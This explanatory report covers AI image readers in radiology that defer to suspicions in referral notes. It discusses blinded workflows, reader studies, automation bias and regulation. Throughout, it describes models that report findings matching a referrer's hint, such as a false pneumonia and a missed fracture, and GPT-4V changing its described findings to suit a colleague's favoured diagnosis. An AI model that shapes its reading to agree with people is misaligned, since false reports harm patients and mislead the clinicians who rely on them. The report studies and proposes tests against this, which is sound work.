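|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note from the start | One reading, made with the note | The reading and the note | She checks the draft against the image, but gets no warning that note and image conflict | One run |
| Image only | One reading, made without the note | The reading and, separately, the note | She weighs the note herself | One run, plus her time on false alarms that the note would have prevented |
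| Image first, then note | A locked first reading, a revised reading and the reason for each change | Both readings, with the changes marked | She checks each change against the image | Two runs, one after the other |
| Parallel passes | Three readings from separate runs | One main reading, with disagreements marked | She checks the image, knowing which text each run received | Three runs at once, plus her time on each disagreement |

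**If the system sees the full note from the start**, it correctly attributes the small left lung to surgery, but it wrongly reports pneumonia at the base of the right lung and doesn't mention the rib. The radiologist has read the same note and has no image-only reading to make her doubt the draft, so she may sign it. The referrer may then take the report as independent confirmation of her own suspicion. An instruction to prefer the image might have prevented the false report of pneumonia, but it would not have left a record of how the system read the image alone.

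**Image only.** The system finds no pneumonia, which is useful independent evidence. But without the note, it has no information about the operation, so it reports that part of the left lung may have collapsed, possibly because a tumor is blocking the airway. It also misses the fracture. A careful radiologist will read the note and dismiss the collapse. If she is busy, or if the ward receives the AI's output before she has checked it, the patient could be frightened and have an unnecessary CT scan.

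**Image first, then note.** The system gives the same image-only reading, the software locks it, and the note then arrives in the same session. The system correctly withdraws its finding of collapse, citing the operation. It also changes "lungs clear" to "faint shadow at the right base". The radiologist can see that the system reported this shadow only after reading the word "pneumonia", so she looks again and rejects it. Nothing in this workflow ensures that the system re-examines the ribs.

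The FDA's 2004 guidance on trials of imaging agents, such as contrast dyes, is a good model for the locking step. In sequential unblinding, readers first evaluate the images with no patient information, and the trial locks that evaluation so that nobody can change it. The readers then evaluate the images again with more information, and the trial locks that result too. The guidance recommends deciding in advance which evaluation is the main one, and recording what readers see separately from how they interpret it.

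A hospital could use that separation to decide which changes to allow. The note can change the meaning of a finding, as the operation did for the small lung. If the system changes its description of what is visible, it should have to mark the place on the image so that the radiologist can check. The system can mark a place where there is nothing, but the radiologist can catch this more easily than an unexplained change of wording.

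The workflow fails if nobody opens the first reading. It also fails if the hospital stores only the revised reading, because the workflow is then a slower version of the full-note workflow.

**Parallel passes.** The system reads the image in three separate sessions, and no session receives another's answer:

| Text supplied with the image | Left lung | Right lung | Right rib |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Possible collapse | Clear | Not mentioned |
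| Facts without "?pneumonia" | Small after surgery | Clear | Fracture |
| Full note | Small after surgery | Pneumonia | Not mentioned |

Given only the facts from the note, the model corrected its reading of the left lung and found the rib fracture. The full note adds only "?pneumonia", so either that phrase or random variation between runs must have made the model report pneumonia and miss the fracture. The software can repeat both runs to see which explanation is more likely. The radiologist then looks at the right lung and the rib, and reports the fracture.

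A disagreement between the readings shows her where to look but not which reading is correct, and she should not settle it by majority vote. All three readings come from one model looking at one image, so if it can't detect rib fractures, all three will miss them. Two of the readings are also based on the same facts. The full-note reading may be the correct one, because a referrer who has examined the patient can be right about a faint shadow.

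The main drawback is the time this takes from the radiologist. In Lee and colleagues' test, patients' own indications turned about three in ten initially correct answers wrong and corrected other answers, so disagreements could be very common with a weak model. If a hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day, 30% of them produce a disagreement, and each disagreement takes a minute to settle, the radiologist spends an hour a day on them. She would probably start to dismiss the warnings, and the workflow would fail. The hospital could limit the warnings to findings that would change the patient's treatment.

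Even so, parallel passes look like the best of these workflows for software, because computing time is cheap and the extra passes don't make the full-note reading any worse. A hospital that finds three passes too complicated could drop the facts pass. It would still see where the note changed the reading, but would not know whether the facts or the suspicion was responsible.

### Leaks that defeat blinding

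An image-only reading is a useful check only if the model didn't receive the referrer's suspicion. The type of scan can reveal it. Radiologists time the contrast dye differently when they are looking for a clot in the lungs, so the images show the referrer's concern even if the software removes all the text. The name of the examination may also reveal it, and the header of an image file can contain the reason for the request. To limit such clues, the FDA guidance recommends that fully blinded readers not know the trial's enrollment criteria, but it acknowledges that readers can sometimes tell from the image whether a patient has had contrast.

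Devices on the image are harder to remove. A chest drain suggests that somebody has already diagnosed air or fluid around the lung. Covering up the drain would be a mistake, because the model should report it and can reasonably treat it as a clue. But if the model answers "pneumothorax" for such an image, a tester should not count that as proof that it detected the air. Comparing results for patients with and without drains would show how much the model relies on them.

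Earlier reports can carry a suggested diagnosis from one examination to the next, but withholding them also has risks. Kim and colleagues reviewed 656 delayed diagnoses. According to a summary by Sorantin and colleagues, relying too much on an earlier report contributed to 12% of the cases, and failing to consult earlier images or reports contributed to 11%. One compromise is to give the model the earlier images at the start and the earlier reports only in the full-note pass. The software then has to keep phrases such as "follow-up of pneumonia" out of the other passes.

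Leaks are hardest to prevent in the facts pass, because something has to remove the suggested diagnosis from the note. A simple word filter would delete some needed facts and miss some suggestions. In the cirrhosis patient's request, deleting "pneumonia" would remove her recent illness, which the reader needs to know about, but leave "evidence of PNA?" in the note. A language model would probably do better, but it could also drop or reword facts.

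Even if the hypothesis is deleted completely, the remaining facts may imply it. "Started antibiotics yesterday for chest infection" is a fact about treatment that also states a diagnosis. Referrers also choose facts to suit their suspicions. A doctor who mentions a long flight and a swollen calf is thinking of a blood clot, even if she doesn't write the word. The reader should use these facts, since they make a clot more likely. But the radiologist may mistake agreement between the facts pass and the full-note pass for independent support for the referrer's opinion.

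Leaks in redaction also make deference look smaller than it is. Suppose adding the suggested diagnosis would change 20% of a model's answers, but the redactor leaves the diagnosis recognizable in 40% of the notes. If the model responds to a recognizable hint as strongly as to the original words, its answers with the redacted and original notes will differ in only 12% of cases.

A developer can check whether redacted notes still reveal the referrer's suspicion by giving them, without the images, to a language model and asking it to name the suspicion. Some guesses will be correct however well the notes are redacted, because a good doctor's suspicion is based on the facts of the case. So the developer should also have the model guess from facts that someone else collected, for comparison. If it guesses much better from the redacted notes, the redactor is probably leaving in the referrer's opinion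 or her selection of facts.

Hospitals can already get facts that don't depend on the referrer's wording from patients and imaging technologists. In a 2017 study by Doshi, which Castillo and colleagues review, patients having abdominal CT scans filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, previous surgery and the location of their pain. With the questionnaire, one radiologist identified the cause of the pain in seven more of 100 cases and the other in four more. In a 2019 study by Maizlin and Somers, radiologists judged that extra clinical details from technologists were important in 173 of 250 examinations. Neither study measured whether the extra facts reduced deference, and patients' answers may include their own theories about their illnesses. Still, asking patients where they have pain may be easier than removing a doctor's opinion from a referral note.

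### When hiding the note is unsafe

Someone has to read the full note before the scan. It may mention an allergy to contrast dye, a pregnancy or an implant that makes MRI dangerous, and the suspected diagnosis often determines which scan the patient needs. Castillo and colleagues describe hospitals where the radiologist reads the request and chooses the scanning protocol before the examination. If the same radiologist later interprets the images, she already knows what the referrer suspects, so requiring her to look at the images before the note can't fully blind her. The software can still read the images without the note, which is another reason to withhold the note from the model until it has produced a first reading, even where doing the same for people is impractical.

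Whoever interprets the image should know about any previous operation before issuing a report. Otherwise, they may mistake a normal result of surgery, such as a missing organ or a small lung, for disease and send the patient for more tests. They should also know where the patient feels pain. In Sarwar's experiment with foot X-rays, a drawing that marked the sore place improved the detection of fractures and cut the average reading time from 53 seconds to 50. Human readers should get these facts before they first look at the image, since Berbaum's readers gained so little from a late history. The hospital can share these facts and withhold only the suggested diagnosis.

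An image-only pass by software is safe as long as nobody acts on it alone. It becomes dangerous if the hospital sends it to the ward as a finished report or uses it to move a patient down the queue. If the software finds nothing urgent in the image but the note describes sudden chest pain and collapse, the hospital should keep the patient near the front of the queue.

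## Testing the clinician and the AI together

Most AI products for reading images support a radiologist, so a model's own switch-to-wrong rate does not show how many patients it will harm. The radiologist may catch an AI error caused by the referral note, or she may accept it because she has read the same note and the AI's answer seems to confirm the note.

Suppose 100 patients arrive with misleading notes. Model A defers to 20 of the notes, and the radiologists accept five of the resulting errors. Model B defers to only ten, but its drafts are more convincing and the radiologists accept eight of the errors. Model B looks safer when a developer tests it alone, but more patients get a wrong report. Some of those patients would have got a wrong report without AI, since the note can mislead a radiologist directly. Measuring how much harm the AI adds requires testing it with radiologists.

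### Three opinions that rest on one

In the earlier example, an AI combined a referrer's odds of 4 for pneumonia with an X-ray that counted mildly against it and reached the correct odds of 2 (67%). A radiologist who has read the same note also reaches 2 on her own. If she then treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, she multiplies the two odds and reports 4 (80%). The referrer then multiplies the report's odds by her own starting odds of 4 and gets 16 (94%).

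If the prior odds are *O* and the image's likelihood ratio is *L*, the referrer should reach odds of *O* × *L* but reaches *O*³ × *L*². All three now rate pneumonia as likely, although only the referrer's original suspicion favored it.

Radiologists do seem to make this kind of mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without the output of an image-only classifier. The model of their behavior that fitted best had them treating the AI's output as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. It also had them giving the AI only about a quarter of the weight that its output would deserve if it were independent. (The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.)

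That caution limits the damage. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist in the example would reach odds of about 2.2, or a probability of 69%, which is nearly right. The referrer would still reach 90% by counting her own opinion again. But the weights come from an AI that displayed only probabilities, and radiologists might give more weight to a well-written draft report. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that the studies it found had not tested directly.

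Agreement between radiologists can mislead in the same way. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), a measure of agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the AI. The AI may have helped them all find the right answer, or they may all have followed the same output. *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems* (Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 37 studies and found that AI raised agreement between readers more clearly than any other outcome. A second radiologist is therefore a weaker check on the first if both have seen the same AI draft.

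Radiologists may also be least suspicious of an AI when it supports a mistake they are already inclined to make. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists about software that detects bleeding in the brain, found that 51% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them and 3% when it didn't. These answers are self-reported, but if a radiologist half believes a misleading referral note, an AI that defers to the note will agree with her.

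Hospital records can't show how often radiologists defer to the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 53,880 AI-analyzed scans for blood clots in the lungs. The AI flagged about 10.7% of scans. In 1.7% of all scans, the AI flagged a clot but the radiologist reported none, so radiologists agreed with roughly five flags in six. The records don't show how many of those clots the radiologists would have reported without the AI.

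### How a multi-reader study works

In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists read the same set of images with and without the AI. In the crossover version, each radiologist reads every case both ways. The reading with AI comes before the one without it in half of these pairs, so that practice doesn't favor either condition. A washout period between the two readings gives the radiologists time to forget the cases.

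*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study of this kind, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. In the first session they read one set of cases with AI and the other without, and at least four weeks later they swapped. Agarwal and colleagues used a gap of at least two weeks in one of their designs and checked whether it was long enough. Radiologists moved toward the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

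The result of such a study depends on which radiologists and which cases happened to be in it. Roughly:

> variance of the measured effect = (variance between readers ÷ number of readers) + (variance between cases ÷ number of cases) + (remaining variance ÷ number of readings)

Suppose the AI's effect on accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between readers and 30 between cases, and the remaining variation between individual readings has a standard deviation of 50. Nine readers and 20 cases give a standard error of about 8 points. Recruiting ten times as many readers reduces it only to about 7, because everyone still reads the same 20 cases. Keeping nine readers and using ten times as many cases reduces it to about 3.

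Studies often ignore that readings by the same person or of the same case are related. Kim and colleagues chose their sample size by counting readings; they needed 208 and collected 360. Their test of how false alarms affected inexperienced readers used 30 pairs of ratings from three people and ten cases, so the p-value understates the uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues allowed for errors that cluster by radiologist and by patient, which is the better approach.

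### Varying the note and the AI together

To measure deference in the whole chain, a study has to vary whether the note is correct or misleading, whether the AI sees it, and whether the radiologist sees it. Of the eight combinations, only seven are distinct, because the note's content can't matter when neither the AI nor the radiologist sees it. Three more conditions without AI, in which the radiologist has a correct note, a misleading note or no note, bring the total to ten.

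The misleading notes are the important ones for safety. These invented figures show the share of readings that end in the wrong diagnosis:

| Misleading notes only | AI did not see the note | AI saw the note | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist did not see the note | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Radiologist saw the note | 16% | 28% | 12 points |

The 12-point increase is the harm from giving the AI the note in ordinary practice, where radiologists read notes. Part of that harm would occur with any wrong AI output. The 4-point increase in the top row measures that part, because the radiologist there has no note for the AI to agree with. **The harm from apparent agreement is the difference between the two increases, 12 − 4 = 8 points.** For the comparison to work, the researchers must generate the AI's outputs in advance and show the same ones in both rows.

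A radiologist who recognized that the AI was repeating a note she had already read would give the repetition no extra weight, so her increase in the bottom row would be close to zero. Some of the eight points could appear without double counting, because a reader whom the note has already made unsure needs less further evidence to cross her diagnostic threshold. The patient gets a wrong report either way, but to separate the two explanations, researchers should record probabilities as well as diagnoses.

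Repeating the comparison with correct notes shows what the hospital would lose by withholding notes from the AI. The conditions without AI show whether the radiologist would do better with no AI.

A full crossover is impractical because each radiologist would have to read the same X-ray ten times, and a radiologist who sees it once with "?pneumonia" and once with "?pneumothorax" will realize that the notes are made up. It would be better for each radiologist to read each case once, with the conditions rotating between radiologists. Most notes should also be true, or radiologists will learn to distrust them, a risk that Norman and colleagues also guarded against.

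The study would need about 670 readings in each of the table's four cells, or 2,700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the eight-point difference. Allowing for clustering and adding the correct notes would raise that total. Even without those additions, the study would be more than seven times the size of Kim and colleagues' study, but much smaller than that of Agarwal and colleagues, who collected about 21,000 readings.

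Their experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to this design. They varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history, which included the referrer's indication, vital signs and laboratory results. But the AI never received the history, and the histories were the patients' own, so the experiment couldn't produce a deferred error. **As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied whether the note was misleading, whether the AI received it and whether the radiologist saw it.** *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), a November reanalysis of the same data, leaves out the readings with a history.

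The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions helped when they were confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when they were uncertain. The history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the reference standard, and its effect did not detectably depend on whether they also had the AI. However, the five experts who set the main standard had also seen the histories, so some of that gain may only reflect agreement among people who had seen the same history.

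### What readers do when the AI is wrong

Experiments on automation bias usually give radiologists some wrong AI answers and count how many they accept. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known one, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table compares the study's results with the ratings Kim and colleagues' readers gave to ten normal vessels that the AI had marked as aneurysms.

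| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Normal vessels rated certainly normal, no AI | Normal vessels rated certainly normal, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography figures compare readings made after right and wrong AI suggestions, with no comparison to unaided reading, so they don't show how many errors the AI caused. Kim and colleagues' comparison is better because it uses the same vessels with and without the false mark. The very experienced readers' results did not change overall, but there were only three such readers. The inexperienced readers also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these normal vessels with the AI, up from nine without it.

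The same software helped those inexperienced readers when it was right. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A test with only false alarms would have made the software look purely harmful.

Other recent experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (2025), AI led residents to correct their diagnosis in 4.1% of children and to abandon a correct one in 1.5%. This was a net gain, but residents abandoned more than one correct diagnosis for every three wrong ones they corrected.

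Inexperienced readers seem to follow wrong advice more often, but experience may not predict who benefits overall from AI. Agarwal and colleagues report that *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a secondary analysis of their data, could not predict the benefit from radiologists' characteristics or their accuracy without AI. Both can be true because a novice can gain more from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice. A hospital shouldn't assume that senior radiologists will catch every error caused by deferring to the AI.

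Radiologists catch some AI errors. In the study of children's fractures, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them, but this count leaves out every AI error that most of them accepted. Doctors also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), those looking for early cancer in the gullet disregarded a correct AI suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

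A test of deference should ask what the radiologist would do next as well as what they diagnose, because the diagnosis may not be the best outcome to score. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave residents wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that the residents had put in the correct category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Scoring only the category would have missed these changes.

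None of these experiments was designed to make the AI's error match a suspicion in the referral note. Kim and colleagues' readers didn't even get the patient's age unless they asked. When an AI makes an error by deferring to the note, the note appears to support that error, so radiologists could well accept it more often than they accepted the errors in these experiments.

### When the advice arrives, and whether warnings help

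Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images. In many other studies, the radiologist decides first and then sees the AI's output. Vasey and colleagues found that studies using this order reported improvements more often.

The order may not have caused the improvement, because a radiologist who revises her answer after seeing the AI has also looked at the image again, which could help by itself. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects in the design where they always added the AI last. A fair test would give a comparison group a second look without AI.

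*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes MASAI, a large breast-screening trial in which radiologists in the AI group read each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. That group found 244 cancers, compared with 203 with standard screening, and the AI did not affect the rate of false positives. But the trial can't show how much the reading order contributed, because the AI also determined which mammograms got a second radiologist, and the comparison group had no AI.

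Recording the radiologist's own reading before the AI draft appears is still sensible, because it leaves evidence of what the AI changed. However, it probably takes longer. Kim and colleagues' readers took 136 seconds per case instead of 179 when the AI draft came first, and a hospital that asks for a full reading beforehand may lose most of that saving. Recording the reading first also doesn't prevent the referral note from influencing a radiologist who has already read it.

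Warning clinicians about an AI's limits has not worked well. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples and tested their understanding of the instructions. The radiologists still seem to have treated the AI's output as independent of what they saw on the X-ray. Labelling the output "this AI has seen the referral note" might therefore change very little. Showing the AI's image-only reading beside its full-note reading gives the radiologist something specific to check, and the factorial study could include this comparison as another condition.

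The form of an explanation may matter more. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, studied how explanations affect radiologists. According to the trade summary *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning gave the best diagnostic performance, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A model that defers poses a further risk. In Buckley and colleagues' study, GPT-4V described different findings on the same X-ray depending on which diagnosis a colleague favored, and a radiologist could find such an explanation persuasive.

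### From the experiment to the hospital

Reader studies differ from hospital work in ways that researchers have hardly measured. Boone and colleagues (2012), in *Systematic review: bias in imaging studies*, screened 11,247 abstracts for research on how study conditions affect readers, and found 12 usable studies. These studies found no evidence that remembering cases biased the results, but Boone and colleagues call the question poorly researched. Only three studies varied how common the disease was, and two of those tested only levels well below the ones researchers often use. None tested the effect of concealing the prevalence from readers.

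This gap matters because Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, found that on average 49% of patients in reader studies had cancer. A radiologist who expects disease in half of her cases may accept a false alarm more readily than one who expects it in one case out of 100. This is consistent with Littlefair and colleagues' experiment, in which raised expectations led to more false nodules.

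Zhao and colleagues reviewed 34 studies, with a median of 5.5 readers and about 160 images. AI raised pooled sensitivity from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. They had concerns about bias in half of the studies, mainly because of the order of the readings. Four studies had no washout and let readers revise their first answer. New studies of report-writing models can be small too. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), three radiologists read 50 X-rays in a balanced order but without a formal washout.

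Gains in these studies may not hold in ordinary practice. Vasey and colleagues found six studies in representative clinical settings, where readers had the usual clinical information. Of the 20 results tested for significance, 16 showed no difference with AI and four showed an improvement.

Automation-bias experiments also make the AI wrong unusually often. It was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's later cases, and *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) deliberately set the rate at one in three. Radiologists may check a product less when it is nearly always right, so the experiments could underestimate how often they accept an error. They could also overestimate it, because carelessness in an experiment harms no patient. The acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to any particular hospital, but differences between conditions, such as the eight-point difference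 in the table, should carry over somewhat better.

A hospital could measure part of the effect directly by randomly giving radiologists either the image-only draft or the full-note draft while they read the real referral notes as usual. Independent readers would later determine which notes had been misleading. If the true error rates were the 16% and 28% in the table and one note in ten was misleading, the trial would need about 3,700 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would measure the full 12 points of harm from giving the AI the note, but not the share due to apparent agreement, because measuring that share would require hiding notes from radiologists who are treating real patients.

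## Meeting regulatory and reporting requirements, and monitoring in use

No regulator in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to have set a test for deference to a referral note. Manufacturers and hospitals have to work from general duties, such as describing a product's inputs and managing its risks. Some of these duties are binding law, while others come from official guidance on what a regulator would like to see, or from drafts that may still change. The rules described here are those in place in early December 2026.

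### United States

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical device law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption excludes software intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image. A vision-language model that reads an X-ray therefore doesn't qualify, however much text it also receives. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes the researcher Bill Lotter, who expects the revision to have little effect on traditional radiology AI.

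The revision matters more for software that never receives the image. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes a new example, in which software turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. The FDA now applies enforcement discretion to such software, meaning it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. The text model described earlier is similar, but it drafts an impression from the indication as well as the findings. The example mentions only the findings, so it is unclear whether discretion extends to a tool that also receives the indication. If it does, the model could defer to the referrer without the FDA having checked for this. A hospital that connects a regulated image reader to an unregulated summarizer should test the two together.

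Software that the FDA regulates must meet the binding rules for its device type. For medical image analyzers, which include detection software, the manufacturer must describe the algorithm's inputs and outputs and show that the device improves readers' performance. The test cases must include enough patients from important subgroups, such as those defined by "clinically relevant confounders, effect modifiers" and other diseases. The label must describe situations in which the device may fail. A model that drafts whole reports may not fit any existing device type, in which case the FDA could write new requirements when it authorizes the first such model.

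Two FDA guidance documents on computer-assisted detection, both revised in 2022, recommend reader studies that compare radiologists' performance with and without the software. They also recommend that, if experts set the reference standard, the manufacturer report what clinical information those experts used, which would show whether they had read the referral note. But the documents cover software that marks places on an image, and they don't describe a test in which the accompanying text is wrong.

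Broader guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes the 67-page document, which covers managing a product from design to use, including its user interface and risks. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* adds that the FDA wants labels to explain the AI's limitations in plain terms. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that in October 2026 the agency made finishing this guidance and drafting advice on generative AI priorities for the next 12 months.

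Under the FDA's final guidance on planned changes to a model, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe future modifications, how it will test each one and what effects it expects. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance creates no enforceable duties. A plan could reasonably cover retraining a model that already takes notes. Adding notes to an image-only product is a much bigger change because the product could then defer to a note for the first time, and a manufacturer should expect to need a new submission.

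The FDA's newest document, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on August 18, 2026, is a discussion paper that the FDA states is neither draft nor final guidance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a regulatory consultancy, lists ten abilities that a manufacturer might test. The list does not mention referral notes by name, but its robustness element includes paraphrased and reordered inputs, and other elements include premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) and automation bias.

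Two FDA proposals would make a deference test more realistic. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA as proposing to evaluate the final product as configured for use, instead of the underlying model alone. The FDA also suggests shadow deployment, in which the product runs on real patients' data but clinicians never see its output. A manufacturer could use this to compare image-only and full-note readings of real requests, including any mistakes in them, without risk to patients.

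A third proposal is less suitable for detecting deference. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favors this trade, partly because studies before sale can bankrupt a company. That may be true of clinical trials, but a misleading-note test needs only stored images and edited text. Finding the same fault through monitoring is slower, because someone has to establish each patient's true diagnosis.

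Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### European Union

The Medical Device Regulation is already binding. Software that provides information for diagnosis is usually in class IIa or higher, so an independent organization called a notified body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must manage risks throughout the product's life, including risks from use errors and foreseeable misuse. It must also support its claims with a clinical evaluation and collect evidence after sale.

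The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes medical devices that need a notified body. These duties are already law but will not apply to AI in regulated products until August 2, 2028, a new date set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the date. A product already on sale by that date will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly.

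Three articles of the Act matter most here. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise from interaction with people.

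The detailed technical standards for high-risk AI are late. The European Parliament's timeline lists one as finished, a standard on quality management that came out in October 2026. A product that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, so until the others are ready, a manufacturer has to choose its own robustness test and defend it.

The Act may also stop applying directly to medical devices before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them from Section A of the Act's product list to Section B (LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes the plan). Most of the Act's high-risk requirements can reach products in Section B only through those products' own legislation. The July amendment has already moved machinery to Section B, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The European Parliament was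 due to vote in December 2026 on the wider reform that contains the medical device proposal, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a statement from an association of German testing companies, opposes taking medical devices out of the Act. The concern is fair, because the Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the Act's explicit provision on automation bias, though the association's members have a commercial interest in testing.

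### United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates image-reading software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate this kind of AI by two decades. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Since June 2025, stricter rules in Great Britain have required manufacturers to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has no specific rules for generative AI that reads images. In October 2026 it was still discussing more suitable frameworks with the FDA, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The MHRA has tried out some products, including Philips software that drafts the impression of a radiology report, in a supervised program called the AI Airlock. It also published ten principles for machine learning in 2021, jointly with the FDA and Health Canada.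 One is to focus on how the human and the AI perform as a team, which supports testing a draft report with radiologists, but the principles are not binding.

### Which general duties reach deference

The last column of this table is interpretation. No regulator or court is known to have applied these duties to a referral note.

| Text | Status | Free-text clinical input | Duty that would reach deference |
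|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for medical image analyzers | Binding | Not named | Describing inputs; testing subgroups; labelling situations in which the device may fail |
| FDA guidance on computer-assisted detection | Final guidance | Not named as a software input | Reader studies; disclosing what the reference-standard experts knew |
| FDA guidance on AI across the life cycle | Draft | Not singled out | Describing inputs; risk management; testing the user interface |
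| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final guidance | Not singled out | Testing each planned change |
| FDA paper on generative AI | Discussion only | Referral notes not named | Robustness; premature closure; automation bias |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Not named | Intended purpose; risk management; clinical evaluation |
| EU AI Act | Law, with device duties from August 2028 | Not named, but within "input data" | Robustness; instructions; human oversight |
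| UK Medical Devices Regulations | Binding | Not named | Risk control; monitoring after sale |

Subgroup testing is probably the most useful of these duties for an American submission. An effect modifier is anything that changes how well the device works, which a misleading note clearly can do. A manufacturer could therefore report accuracy separately for patients with right and wrong notes, as it might for men and women. The FDA might not insist on this, because the regulation seems to be about patients' characteristics and imaging equipment.

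The AI Act's provision on automation bias fits deference imperfectly, because it concerns people who rely too much on AI, whereas deference is an AI relying too much on a person. The provision becomes relevant when the radiologist accepts the AI's error. The robustness requirement fits the AI's own error better, since a wrong suspicion in the referral note conflicts with the image and comes from a person. A manufacturer could object that an honest suspicion is neither an error nor a fault, and that the AI is meant to use it. That objection is reasonable for faint shadows but weak for obvious findings.

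Hospitals will also have duties under the Act. A hospital that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant to the system's intended purpose and sufficiently representative. Since hospitals design their own order forms, a form that asks for a suspected disease but not for symptoms could become partly the hospital's responsibility.

### Cleared products and the referral note

No cleared or approved image reader is publicly known to take the free-text referral note as input. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which do not use generative AI. Harrison.ai's report-drafting software would use the clinical history, but the FDA has not cleared the software.

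This is weak evidence that no such product exists. The FDA's public list of AI devices gives each product's name, maker and type, but not its inputs. A product's published clearance summary gives more detail, though a buyer may still have to ask whether "patient information" means an age or a whole note.

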